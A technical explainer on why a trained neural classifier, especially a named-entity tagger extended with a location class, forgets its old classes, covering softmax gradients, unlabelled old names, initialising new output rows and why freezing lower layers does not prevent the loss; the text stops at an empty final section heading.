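# Adding new output classes to a trained neural network: why old classes are forgotten and why freezing layers does not prevent it

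## What a trained classifier stores, and what forgetting means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, called classes. A spam filter has two classes and a reader of handwritten digits has ten. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm tunes the weights on labelled examples until the network's answers match the labels. Designers choose the list of classes, and it often turns out to be too short. For example, people who use a program to find persons and companies in news reports may later want it to find places too.

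The safe way to add a class is to train a new network from scratch on all the data, old and new. Companies tend to do this periodically despite the computing cost, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). Sometimes they can't, because copyright or privacy rules make the original training data unavailable. Chen and Moschitti address this situation in *Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Using Source Model and Target Data* (2019). The alternative is to keep the trained network, add outputs for the new classes and continue training on whatever new examples are available. This takes much less computing, but the network tends to get worse at the old classes and sometimes stops predicting them entirely.

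### From an input to an answer

After training, a network keeps only the values of its weights. It stores neither the training examples nor an explicit definition of any class, such as "person's name". The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer below. The lower layers together turn an input into a vector of numbers, called its features. The output layer, at the top, has one row of weights per class and turns the features into a score for each class. *iCaRL*, by Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, describes an image classifier in the same way, as a trainable feature extractor with one weight vector per class on top.

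The score of a class is its logit. If $h$ is the vector of features and $w_c$ is the row for class $c$, the logit is

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h,$$

which means multiplying each feature by the matching weight and adding up the results (most networks also add a constant for each class). Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

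The sum in the denominator runs over every class in the output layer.

*Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes a competition in finding names in news text and uses the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad" as an example. For the word "Ekeus", a network might output these invented logits: 3 for person, 1 for organisation, 0 for miscellaneous name and 1 for no name. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.76, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.10, so the network predicts "person".

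Training usually measures how wrong such an answer is with the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is 0.28 when that probability is 0.76 and 2.3 when it is 0.10. A gradient step computes how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew, then moves the weight a little in the opposite direction. The update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Training consists of many such steps, and each uses only the few examples in its own batch. If the current data contain no persons, the loss does not measure how a step affects the network's handling of persons.

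Softmax also ties the classes to one another. If training increases the logit for "person" from 3 to 4, its probability rises to 0.89, and the probability of "organisation" falls from 0.10 to 0.04 even though the organisation logit has not changed. Because of this link, training on examples of a new class also changes the weights of the old ones.

### A tagger that needs a fourth type of name

A sequence labeller does all this at every position of a sequence. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) devotes a chapter to its two classic uses, marking parts of speech and named entities. To mark named entities, the labeller, or tagger, gives each word a label such as person or organisation, or O ("other") if the word is outside any name. In the network that Chen and Moschitti used, the lower layers read the sentence in both directions, so the features for "Baghdad" depend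 on "heads for" as well as on the word itself. The output layer then applies softmax to each word's features in turn. One of their two versions adds a conditional random field on top, which also scores how well neighbouring labels go together. Taggers that use a pretrained language model such as BERT have quite different lower layers but commonly keep the same kind of output layer.

Chen and Moschitti's main experiment serves as a running example. They used the English CoNLL-2003 data, which consist of Reuters news stories with four types of name marked by hand: persons, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names, such as "Italian" and the 1000 Lakes Rally. They split the training text 80/20, replaced every location label in the larger part with O, and trained a tagger on that part for the other three types. They then trained the tagger to recognise locations using only the smaller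 part, which contains 1,637 location labels.

The old classes here are persons, organisations and miscellaneous names, and the new class is location. Each type takes two labels, one for the first word of a name and one for the words that follow, so the output layer grows from seven rows to nine. The tagger has already seen many place names, and it was trained to label every one of them O.

This first tagger reached an F1 score of 91.35 out of 100 on the three old types. F1 combines precision, the share of marked names that are correct, with recall, the share of names in the text that the tagger finds. Extending the tagger to new types can lower this score.

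### Fine-tuning and freezing

Fine-tuning a network means continuing its training from its existing weights, usually with a small learning rate. Full-network fine-tuning lets every layer change. Freezing a layer means holding its weights fixed while other layers train. Output-only training freezes every layer except the output layer.

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) compares these options for an image classifier that must learn a second task. Freezing everything and training only the new output weights preserves performance on the old task, but the new task tends to suffer because the existing features miss some of what distinguishes the new classes. Fine-tuning the shared layers improves the new task and damages the old one. Freezing only the lowest layers is a compromise, but it still lowered accuracy on the new task in their experiments. Joint training on the data of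 all classes at once gave the best results and is the reference for what is attainable, but it needs the old data and becomes slower with every addition.

Changing the lower layers can damage a class even if its own row of weights stays the same. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that a row of the output layer is useful only in combination with the features it was trained on. Whenever the lower layers change, the features change too, and all the rows need updating to match. If a class's row isn't updated, the network's outputs for that class shift uncontrollably. This explanation makes freezing the lower layers seem like an obvious fix, because the features would then stay the same.

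### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network that learns something new tends to lose, quickly and drastically, what it had learned before. This is called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. Neural network researchers in the 1980s expected some loss but thought it might be mild. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and others guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

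Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that training a neural network on new material can quickly erase what it learned before. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the experiment. A small network first mastered 17 sums involving the number one, such as 1+1 and 9+1, and then trained on 17 sums involving two. Within five passes over the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. After five more it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none of them right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually, and this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to call the network's forgetting "catastrophic". Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another, and tried several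 changes to the design, none of which solved the problem.

According to French, a network forgets because the same weights serve everything it has learned. The weights that solve the first task are one point in the space of all possible settings. Training on the second task moves the network to another point, and nothing ensures that this point works for the first task. Van de Ven and colleagues stress that the same network can learn both tasks if the examples are mixed together, so lack of capacity is not the cause.

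Forgetting here means a drop in performance, but the information is not always gone. French reports that networks that seemed to have lost their first task entirely could often relearn it very quickly, so some trace of it must have survived in the weights. Later work found cases where more of the information was lost.

Larger and better pretrained networks have not made the problem go away. In *Diagnosing Representation Dynamics in NER Model Extension*, Zhang, de La Chevasnerie and Fabre (2025) took a French tagger built on a pretrained language model and trained it on persons, locations and organisations in transcribed speech. They then continued training on a smaller set rich in phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers and customer IDs. F1 on the old classes fell from 63.1 to 42.2 for locations, from 62.0 to 53.9 for persons and from 83.6 to 79.0 for organisations. When they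 trained on all seven types together, the three old scores stayed within two points of their original values. So the old and new types can share a network, and the damage came from learning them in sequence. The damage was also very uneven, which is easy to miss when forgetting is called "catastrophic".

A network that never changed would forget nothing, but it would also learn nothing. Researchers call this tension the stability–plasticity dilemma, and most remedies for forgetting make the network somewhat less able to learn. Researchers are still working on the dilemma, particularly for taggers. *Exploring Stability-Plasticity Trade-offs for Continual Named Entity Recognition* (2025) addresses it by combining the tagger's weights from before and after an update.

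### Choosing among all the classes

How much a network appears to have forgotten depends heavily on what it has to decide at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell pianos from guitars and later saxophones from violins. In task-incremental learning, the easier version, the network is given the pair each picture comes from and only has to choose within that pair. In class-incremental learning, one output layer must choose among all four instruments without that information, including between instruments, such as guitar and violin, that never appeared together in training.

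van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias measured the difference in *Three types of incremental learning* (2022). They split the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST collection into five pairs and trained a network on one pair after another, with no protection against forgetting. With the pair given at test time, and separate output weights for each pair, accuracy averaged 84 per cent. With all ten digits to choose from it was 20 per cent, against 98 for joint training. Twenty per cent is what a network would score by getting the last two digits right and every earlier one wrong.

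Adding a location class to the tagger is a problem of the harder kind. Nobody marks the words of an incoming news story as old or new names, and since the new group contains a single type, marking a word as new would give away its type. *GenCNER* (2025) notes that existing work treats adding entity types as a class-incremental problem. *Type-Balanced Contextual Learning for Incremental Named Entity Recognition* (2026) formally states the goal that, after each round of training, the tagger must choose among O and every type from all rounds so far.

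This raises the questions of why a network that must choose among all its classes loses the old ones, and why the common advice to freeze the lower layers does not prevent it. Chen and Moschitti describe training only the output layer as the usual practice for adapting a pretrained network. In the setting that Li and Hoiem studied, this protects the old task because the two tasks have separate output weights. With everything else frozen, none of the weights used for the old task change. That guarantee does not hold when old and new classes share one softmax.

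Van de Ven and colleagues also trained a network on 100 classes of small images, ten classes at a time. They froze the five lowest layers, which were already trained on similar pictures, and trained the two layers above them and the output layer. Every method they compared did as well or better with freezing than without it. But with plain sequential training, the network still ended at 7.7 per cent accuracy over all 100 classes, compared with 50 per cent for joint training. Zhang and colleagues froze their whole pretrained tagger and trained only the output rows for the new types, and the tagger failed to learn any of them.

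## Checking which classes are labelled in the new data

Before adding an output for locations, it helps to check how persons, organisations and miscellaneous names are labelled in the new training text, if at all. People who collect text to teach one new class often label only that class, because labelling the old classes too is slow and expensive. How much the tagger forgets depends heavily on whether and how they labelled the old classes.

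The sentence about Ekeus contains two old-class names and one new-class name. CoNLL's *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, the web page of the 2003 competition, marks "U.N." as an organisation, "Ekeus" as a person and "Baghdad" as a location. New training data could present it in three ways:

| | U.N. | official | Ekeus | heads | for | Baghdad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes labelled | organisation | O | person | O | O | location |
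| Old names marked O | O | O | O | O | O | location |
| Old names absent | – | O | – | O | O | location |

In the last row the two old names are missing from the text itself, which might read "An official heads for Baghdad".

### What each labelling does to the old classes

One formula gives the effect of a label on the logits. With softmax and the cross-entropy loss, the loss changes with the logit of class $c$ at the rate

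$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - t_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the softmax probability of the class, and $t_c$ is 1 for the class in the label and 0 for every other class. A gradient step therefore raises the logit of the labelled class and lowers each of the others in proportion to its current probability.

With the invented logits from before for "Ekeus" (3 for person, 1 for organisation, 0 for miscellaneous, 1 for O) and a new location output that starts at 0, person has a probability of 0.73 and O has 0.10. If the label is "person", the gradient for the person logit is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, so the training step raises that logit a little. The new text therefore keeps training the old classes, as the original data did. If learning locations makes the network worse at recognising people, the next batch with a person in it partly corrects this. This is close to joint training on a smaller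 text, and it may cause almost no forgetting.

*Learning "O" Helps for Learning More* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of how much full labels help. It divides the 66 fine-grained name types in the Few-NERD dataset into eleven groups of six and adds one group at a time. A tagger trained on text with both old and new types labelled scored an F1 of 75.5 on the first six types and 66.3 on all 66. A tagger that saw labels for only the newest group ended at 25.2, even though it used Monaikul and colleagues' 2021 method for protecting old classes. Some of the nine-point drop with full labels must come from the harder task of telling apart 66 types instead of six. Full labels may also not prevent forgetting if the new text is short and has only a handful of examples of some old class.

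Now suppose the label for "Ekeus" is O. The gradient for person becomes +0.73 and the gradient for O becomes −0.90. The step moves the person row of the output layer away from the features of a person's name and moves the O row towards them. These changes are largest where the old tagger was most confident. *Incremental Sequence Labeling* (Qiu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about old classes in general and names two resulting errors: the tagger starts to label old names as O or as the new class. Every old name in such text trains the tagger to reject that name's class.

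Wrongly labelling a name as O (not a name) harms a tagger more than leaving that name out of training. Li, Liu and Shi (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition*, changed the labels of a random share of the names in the CoNLL-2003 training text to O and trained a BERT tagger on the result. F1 was 89.6 with a fifth of the names relabelled, 82.9 with two fifths and 63.8 with three fifths. Relabelling a name removes a correct example and adds a false one, so to separate the two effects they also trained taggers with the relabelled names left out of the loss. The scores of these taggers fell only slowly as the share of names left out grew.

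The same researchers then tried a remedy that doesn't require knowing where the hidden names are. Their second model scores whole phrases instead of words, and during training it treats only a small random sample of the unlabelled phrases as non-names. In a sentence of $n$ words with one hidden name, the chance of sampling that name is below $2/(n-3)$, which is less than 10 per cent when the sentence has more than 23 words. With three fifths of the names hidden, this model still scored 87.7. An extended tagger usually has a harder problem, because all the old names are hidden in its new text, not just some of them.

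When the new data contains no names from the old classes, all its labels are correct. At a word like "official", the tagger might give person a probability of 0.01, so the training step lowers the person logit only very slightly. But no word is labelled "person", so if training on locations happens to damage that class, no example corrects it.

Text with hidden old names is the worst of the three to train on without changes, but it is easier to repair than text with no old names. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Causal Effect from Miscellaneous Other-Class for Continual Named Entity Recognition*, point out that the old names labelled O, once found, are much like stored examples of the old classes. Text with no old names contains no such examples. Remedies that rely on the old network's outputs also work less well on it, because they depend on old names occurring in the new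 text. According to *GenCNER*, this is why one method, L&R, generates artificial sentences containing the old types.

### How much of the "other" label consists of names

The label O means only "none of the classes labelled this time", so it can cover ordinary words, names from old classes and names from classes that nobody has asked for yet. In Zheng and colleagues' example, "Europe" is labelled as a location in the round of training that teaches locations and as O in every other round. Researchers call this change in O's meaning the semantic shift of the non-entity type.

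In the running example, the English CoNLL-2003 training text has 203,621 words and punctuation marks. *Dependency-Aware Named Entity Recognition with Relative and Global Attentions* (2019) counts 11,128 of them in names of persons, 10,025 in organisations, 4,593 in miscellaneous names and 8,297 in locations. If annotators mark only locations, 195,324 positions carry the label O, and 25,746 of those, or 13 per cent, belong to old classes. All of the old names are then mislabelled, but the other 87 per cent of the O labels are correct, so a quick look at the file may not reveal the problem.

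Zheng and colleagues tested whether the shift does harm by itself. They divided the OntoNotes 5 collection into 18 parts and labelled one name type in each. About 89 per cent of the collection's words are O even when all types are labelled. The tagger kept all the text from earlier rounds, so a lack of old data could not cause forgetting. It still did much worse when the old names in each new part stayed O than when they had their correct labels. So storing old data doesn't make up for false labels in the new data.

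Ma and colleagues found that, after several rounds, most of these taggers' errors were confusions between O and names, mainly ordinary words tagged as names. The features of similar old types, which had been easy to tell apart, had also begun to overlap.

Image segmentation has the same problem. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and pixels outside all the classes count as background. When someone adds a class, the new images typically have labels for that class alone. In the formal definition in *Mitigating Background Shift in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2024), the background at any stage may contain pixels of earlier and later classes. The first experiments in *Prototype-based Incremental Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation* (2020) use new images with the old classes labelled. Forgetting was worse in a further experiment that marked old-class pixels as background,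 but a loss designed for the shifting background helped the network remember the old classes.

Part of the problem is that a single O output competes with every class. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FSE*, avoid this by deciding separately for each type, such as location or person, whether a phrase belongs to it. The new labels then affect only the scores for the new types, and a missing "person" label doesn't count as evidence against "person". The types still share their lower layers, so the old classes can be forgotten and need further protection.

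### The same conflict in the original data

The old tagger's training data had the opposite gap. In the part of the CoNLL text that Chen and Moschitti used for it, roughly 6,600 words in place names were labelled O, nearly 5 per cent of all O labels.

The effect appears as soon as the new training begins. If the old tagger gives "Baghdad" a logit of 4 for O, 1 for organisation and 0 for the rest, and the new location output starts at 0, then O has a probability of 0.91 and location has 0.017. The loss is 4.1, far higher than for a typical word, so the first training steps sharply lower the output for O and raise the one for location. *Modeling the Background for Incremental Learning in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) describes the equivalent in images, where the network may at first give pixels of the new class a high probability of being background, which can make training unstable. It also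 notes that training the new network to copy the old one's outputs can work against the new class, since the old network may strongly predict background for those pixels.

A class that was labelled O in earlier data can be harder to learn when it is added, even after the first steps of training. Ma and colleagues scored each new group of types on text that contained only that group. With Monaikul and colleagues' method, F1 was 72.4 for the first group and 42.2 for the seventh, while a tagger trained with full labels stayed at around 68. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to the several earlier rounds in which future types were labelled O. Similar old types were also labelled O, and this made the features of the future types hard to separate from theirs.

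### Old names in unusual company

Even if all the missing labels are restored, an imbalance remains, because people choose new sentences that contain the new class. *Type-Balanced Contextual Learning for Incremental Named Entity Recognition* gives an example in which the sentences first used to train the tagger on persons mention them about equally often with cities, countries and other locations. In the sentences collected later to train it on organisations, persons appear mostly beside organisations. A tagger trained on these later sentences can overfit to the new class and fail to recognise persons in other contexts.

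To counter it, the researchers paired each new sentence with a copy that had the new-class names deleted. They tested this on I2B2, a medical data set, adding 16 types one at a time. With the old tagger filling in the missing labels, the old types had an average F1 of 41.6. Adding the copies with deletions raised this to 43.6. Adding unchanged copies instead lowered it to 39.8, so the gain didn't come from extra training. A further loss term, which penalises the tagger when its predictions for an old name differ between the sentence and the copy with deletions, raised the average to 44.8. Results for the starting method varied by 2.7 points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the full method beat it in all ten settings tested.

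Correcting the context helps much less than filling in the missing labels. On CoNLL-2003, again with one entity type added at a time, plain fine-tuning gave an average F1 of 40.6 across the types. Using the old tagger to fill in the missing labels raised this to 72.9, and a more careful way of filling them in raised it to 80.6. Also correcting the context added another 1.3 points.

Choosing sentences at random would remove the bias, but Zheng and colleagues found that most sentences in a random sample have no labelled name. Their method's F1 on CoNLL-2003 was 12.8 with random sampling and 80.9 when they favoured sentences containing the new type. A sensible compromise is to collect enough sentences with the new class and add some ordinary text.

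### Three checks before training

The first check is to count the labels. Many tools print the counts, and NVIDIA's *Token Classification (Named Entity Recognition)* includes a log in which 169,578 of the 203,621 positions in the CoNLL text, or 83.28 per cent, are labelled O, meaning they are not part of a name. Persons, organisations and miscellaneous names cover 12.6 per cent of the positions. If a new batch of similar news has none of these labels, the old classes are either present but unlabelled or absent. A count well below the expected share suggests that annotators labelled some old names and missed others. That may be tolerable, since the BERT tagger of Li and colleagues still scored 89.0 with 30 per cent of the names unlabelled, and its score dropped sharply only beyond that.

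A count of the labels doesn't show whether old-class names are absent from the text or present but labelled O, so someone has to read a sample. In news text with only locations marked, about 13 per cent of O positions will be names from the old classes, so reading 100 randomly chosen O positions in their sentences is enough to notice them. If 300 such positions contain none, the true share is probably below 1 per cent.

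The last check is to run the old tagger over the new text, before any training, and list every position where the label is O but the tagger predicts an old class. This finds rare names that a sample would miss, but many entries on the list will be wrong. Ma and colleagues tested a version that compares the old network's features for each word with those of a few stored examples of each old class. At the first extension, it found 99 per cent of the hidden old-class words, but only 57 per cent of its picks were correct. By the seventh, it found 71 per cent, and 75 per cent of its picks were correct.

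Dropping uncertain predictions shortens the list. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Named Entity Recognition without Catastrophic Forgetting*, measure uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. For each predicted class, they keep only the predictions whose entropy is below that class's median. *PLOP* (2020) likewise discards background pixels where the old segmentation network is uncertain. A tagger trained on news may miss names from the old classes in very different text, such as transcribed speech, so an empty list is not a substitute for having a person read the sample.

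It also helps to check what the old tagger predicts for the new class. For words labelled "location", it should mostly predict O. If it often predicts "organisation" instead, the two classes overlap, or the new annotators separated them differently. Ma and colleagues mention a harder case that their method does not handle, where a new type such as "director" lies entirely inside the old type "person". Before training starts, someone then has to decide which label such a name should get and make the old and new data agree.

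## Enlarging the output layer

The weights of the output layer form a matrix with one row per label and one column per feature, and each label also has a constant, its bias. To add $m$ labels to a layer with $n$ rows, a programmer creates a matrix with $n+m$ rows, copies the trained rows into the first $n$ and fills the rest with starting values. The old rows have to keep their order, or the score for "person" will appear under another label. The running example adds two labels, so if the tagger has 768 features per word, as the standard BERT model does, its matrix grows from 5,376 weights to 6,912.

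Enlarging the output layer leaves the old logits unchanged but lowers the old probabilities, because the softmax denominator gains new terms. This is why the probability of "person" fell from 0.76 to 0.73 in the earlier "Ekeus" example, which gives each type a single label for simplicity.

### Models that score whole sequences

A conditional random field has a second set of scores to enlarge. It gives a sequence of labels $Y$ for a sentence $X$ the score

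$$s(X,Y) = \sum_t \left( z_{t,y_t} + T_{y_{t-1},y_t} \right),$$

where $z_{t,y_t}$ is the logit of the chosen label at word $t$ and $T$ holds a transition score for every pair of neighbouring labels. Softmax then runs over all possible label sequences instead of over the labels of one word. The transition scores let the tagger learn, for example, that the label for a later word of a location should not follow O. Chen and Moschitti store them in a square matrix with a row and a column for each label and for two markers, the start and the end of the sentence. Going from seven labels to nine therefore enlarges the matrix from 9 × 9 to 11 × 11 and adds 40 scores.

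Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a training loss for inputs that are longer than their label sequences, when nobody has marked which part of the input belongs to which label. Speech recognisers use it to turn sound into letters. At every time step the network outputs a probability for each symbol and for a "blank", so adding a class means adding one more symbol. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks gives the final text. The loss adds up the probabilities of all the step-by-step outputs that reduce to the correct text.

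*Detecting m6A RNA modification from nanopore sequencing using a semi-supervised learning framework* (Teng, Stoiber and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of extension to a network that reads RNA from the electric current through a tiny pore. The network could read the four standard bases, and Teng and colleagues added a symbol for m6A, a chemically modified form of the base A, which took its outputs from five to six, including the blank. They replaced the whole last layer with a randomly initialised one and retrained at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. The extended network read 87 per cent of bases correctly in unmodified synthetic RNA and 88 per cent in modified RNA. Guppy, a reader for the standard bases, read 93 per cent correctly in the unmodified RNA and 78 per cent in the modified RNA. Discarding the old rows was acceptable because the new training data had labels for every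 base, but it would be a bad idea for a tagger whose new text marks only locations.

### Starting values for the new rows

Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual Learning in Deep Networks*, write the logit in a form that helps with choosing starting values:

$$z_c = \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\angle(w_c, h) + b_c.$$

A logit depends on the length of the class's weight row, the length of the feature vector, the angle between them and the bias. Small random values give a new row a short length and a random direction, so its logit starts near zero for every input. Chen and Moschitti instead drew the new weights from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the trained weights. The new row then has the same scale as the old ones, but its direction is still random.

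A new row with random weights contains no information about its class. Harun and Kanan (2025), in *A Good Start Matters*, added 73 classes of places to an image classifier with 1,000 classes and tested it before any further training. With random new rows, it classified none of the new images correctly. Setting each new row to the average feature vector of its class raised accuracy on the new images to 21 per cent. Using least squares to calculate the rows that best fit the labels directly from the features gave 48 per cent, but lowered accuracy on the old classes from 78.2 to 75.8 per cent.

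Harun and Kanan also trained the output layer on five such groups of places in turn, with the lower layers frozen and stored old images making up half of each batch. Accuracy on the new classes was 49.7 per cent from a random start and 57.3 per cent from a least-squares start. With half as many training steps and a smaller store, the accuracies were 43.3 and 55.3 per cent. Accuracy on the old classes was about the same for both starts, so a good start mainly helps the new classes, especially when training is short.

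When the old data labelled the new class O, the O row already points in roughly the right direction. Cermelli and colleagues, in *Modeling the Background for Incremental Learning in Semantic Segmentation*, copy it into each new row and lower the bias of O and of every copy by $\ln(m+1)$. The O row and its $m$ copies then share the old probability of O equally, and the probabilities of the old name classes do not change. For "Baghdad", with logits of 4 for O, 1 for organisation and 0 for the rest, O has a probability of 0.92 before the enlargement. With one copied row, O and location both have a logit of $4 - \ln 2 = 3.31$ and a probability of 0.46. The loss on the label "location" is 0.78, compared with 4.1 when the new logit starts at zero.

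In their experiments on adding one object class to a segmentation network that knew 19, this starting point raised the new class's score from 11.9 to 22.1. The score is the overlap between predicted and true pixels as a percentage of their combined area. When five classes were added one at a time, their average score rose from 4.5 to 13.5. Joint training still scored far higher, above 70 in both cases.

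The copied row also scores high on ordinary background. A word like "official", which had a probability of 0.98 for O before the copy, has 0.49 for O and 0.49 for location afterwards. *Attribution-aware Weight Transfer* (Goswami, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) therefore copies only some of the weights. It estimates which weights in the background row contribute most to classifying the new class as background, adds those to a random row and leaves the background row unchanged. With ten classes arriving one at a time, this raised the overall score of Cermelli and colleagues' method from 13.9 to 26.0. It raised the score of SSUL, a method that freezes the lower layers and the old rows, only from 59.3 to 60.7.

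By the same reasoning, the best row to copy is the one for the label that the old network usually gives the new class. For m6A, that would probably be the row for A. For a new type that the old tagger usually marks as an organisation, it would be the organisation row.

### What one training step does to each row

The earlier formula for the effect of a label on the logits, $p_k - t_k$, follows in a few lines from the softmax. For an example labelled $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

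$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The first term changes with $z_k$ at the rate $-1$ if $k$ is the labelled class and 0 otherwise, which is $-t_k$. The second changes at the rate $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. Together they give $p_k - t_k$. Since $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, increasing a weight changes the logit in proportion to the matching feature, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - t_k)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = p_k - t_k.$$

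For an example of a new class, a gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ therefore does two things:

$$w_{\text{new}} \leftarrow w_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(1 - p_{\text{new}})\,h, \qquad w_{\text{old}} \leftarrow w_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,p_{\text{old}}\,h.$$

The new row moves towards the example's features, and each old row moves away from them in proportion to the probability its class receives. The probabilities sum to one, so the upward push on the new logit equals the sum of the downward pushes on the others.

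For "Baghdad" with a copied O row, the gradient is −0.54 for location, +0.46 for O, +0.05 for organisation and +0.02 each for person and miscellaneous. If the new logit starts at zero instead, the gradient is −0.98 for location and +0.91 for O. Copying the O row therefore roughly halves the gradient for O at the first step, but barely changes the gradients for the old name types.

The pushes on old rows shrink during training. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) derives the same result and notes that the push on an old class becomes negligible once the network is confident in the new class, or if the new examples' features are nearly at right angles to the old rows. Until then, each step also changes the logits of every other input whose features overlap with $h$, including names of persons and organisations. Repeated steps make the rows unequal in size. Lesort and colleagues found longer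 rows and larger biases for the most recently learned classes, which favours those classes for any input.

The formula also suggests a reason for adding rows before their classes exist. An unused row has a target of 0 on every example, so training lowers its scores on examples of the classes already in use. *Revisiting Continual Semantic Segmentation with Pre-trained Vision Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested spare rows in a segmentation network whose lower layers and old rows were frozen. When ten classes arrived one at a time, the spare rows raised the overall score from 52.0 to 58.0. On a larger data set with 150 classes, the gain was at most one point.

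### Which losses leave the old rows alone

Softmax over all the classes is the usual choice, and several alternatives reduce or remove its effect on the old rows. For the tagger, where new text may contain old names labelled O, they compare as follows:

| Loss | Old rows, when the label is "location" | Person row, when a person's name has the label O |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all classes | fall in proportion to their probability | falls sharply |
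| Softmax with old classes counted as O | fall in proportion to their probability | rises slightly |
| Softmax over all classes, old rows' gradients deleted | unchanged | unchanged |
| Softmax over O and location only | unchanged | unchanged |
| Separate yes/no output for location only | unchanged | unchanged |

Cermelli and colleagues' loss, in the second row of the table, treats the label O as "O or any old class" and takes the logarithm of their combined probability. For "Ekeus" labelled O, with person at 0.73 and location at 0.04, the gradient for person is −0.03 instead of +0.73. This loss was added to a method that already kept the network's outputs close to the old ones. It raised the old classes' score from 51.2 to 57.6 after one new class, and from 1.0 to 12.0, still very low, after five classes added one at a time. Old-class names labelled O become nearly harmless, but words labelled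 "location" still lower the old classes' rows.

Gradient masking, which sets the gradients of the old rows to zero, also stops this. *Continual Learning by Three-Phase Consolidation* (2024) favours it over changing the loss because masking makes it simpler to target particular weight changes without side effects. The probabilities are still computed over all classes, so training raises the new row's score until it exceeds the old rows' scores on new examples. But if the data contain no old examples, nothing prevents the new score from exceeding the old ones on old inputs too.

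Lesort and colleagues tested a strict form of masking that updates only the row of the correct class, with all lower layers frozen. Masked layers did best in two of their three class-incremental tests. But when they trained on all 50 classes of an object dataset together, accuracy was 27 per cent with masking and 76 per cent without it, and the masked result varied widely between runs. Training needs to lower the scores of wrong classes for the rows to separate, so this kind of masking suits only the stage when the old classes are absent.

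A masked softmax leaves the absent classes out of the denominator. If only O and location are included, the other classes get no probability and their rows get no gradient. At least two classes must remain, because a single class would always have a probability of 1 and nothing would be learned. The O row still changes. When the person's name "Ekeus" is labelled O, with logits of 1 for O and 0 for location, the gradient on the O logit is −0.27. This moves the O row towards the features of a person's name, so O may eventually outscore person even though the person row hasn't changed.

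The main drawback of a masked softmax is that training on new examples never compares the new scores with the old ones. A location logit of 5 may be enough to beat O, but training has not established whether it should beat a person logit of 6. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues, 2021) restores the comparison by applying the full softmax to stored old examples and the masked softmax to incoming images. On ten classes of small images, with two classes arriving at a time and each new image used once, accuracy was 42.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent when both kinds of image used the full softmax.

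*Exemplar Masking for Multimodal Incremental Learning* (2024) masks old logits for new examples and new logits for stored old examples, so the cross-entropy loss never compares old logits with new ones. Caccia and colleagues tested an earlier method with the same separation. It reached 35.1 per cent on the ten-class task, and they found that it learned the current classes poorly. On two longer sequences of 20 groups of classes, where the latest group has little effect on the final average, it did about as well as their own method.

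Separate yes/no outputs remove the competition between classes. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns each logit into the probability that the input belongs to that class, whatever the other logits are. The gradient of the loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is $\sigma(z_k) - t_k$, where $t_k$ is the target, and in the output layer it is used to update only that class's row of weights. This protects the old rows only if the loss leaves out their outputs. If the loss includes them with a target of 0, training on an unlabeled name from an old class pushes a confident output for that class strongly down, just as with softmax.

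Cermelli and colleagues compared softmax and yes/no versions of a method that copies the old network's outputs for the old classes. When they added 50 classes to a network trained on 100, the yes/no version scored 34.2 on the old classes and 10.5 on the new ones, while the softmax version scored 21.1 and 25.6. On a smaller data set, with one class added to 19, the yes/no version scored higher on both old and new classes.

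With yes/no outputs, too, training may never compare old and new scores directly, so the highest score may not belong to the right class. The tagger is less exposed to this problem than most networks here. Its person output already had a target of 0 on place names, because the old data labelled them O. If the new text contains persons labelled O, the location output correctly has a target of 0 on them. In that case, each output is trained to reject the other's names, although at different times. If the new text contains no persons, the location output gets no such examples and may respond to persons as well.

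## Training only the output layer: why old classes are still lost

Freezing the lower layers removes one cause of forgetting, because the features of an old input can no longer change. *CIFNet* (2025), which builds an image classifier on a frozen network, adds that this "preserves earlier decision boundaries when new classes arrive". But the boundary between two classes lies where their scores are equal, and those scores also depend on the rows of the output layer, which ordinary training changes. A network with only two features shows how an old class can disappear this way.

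### A two-feature example

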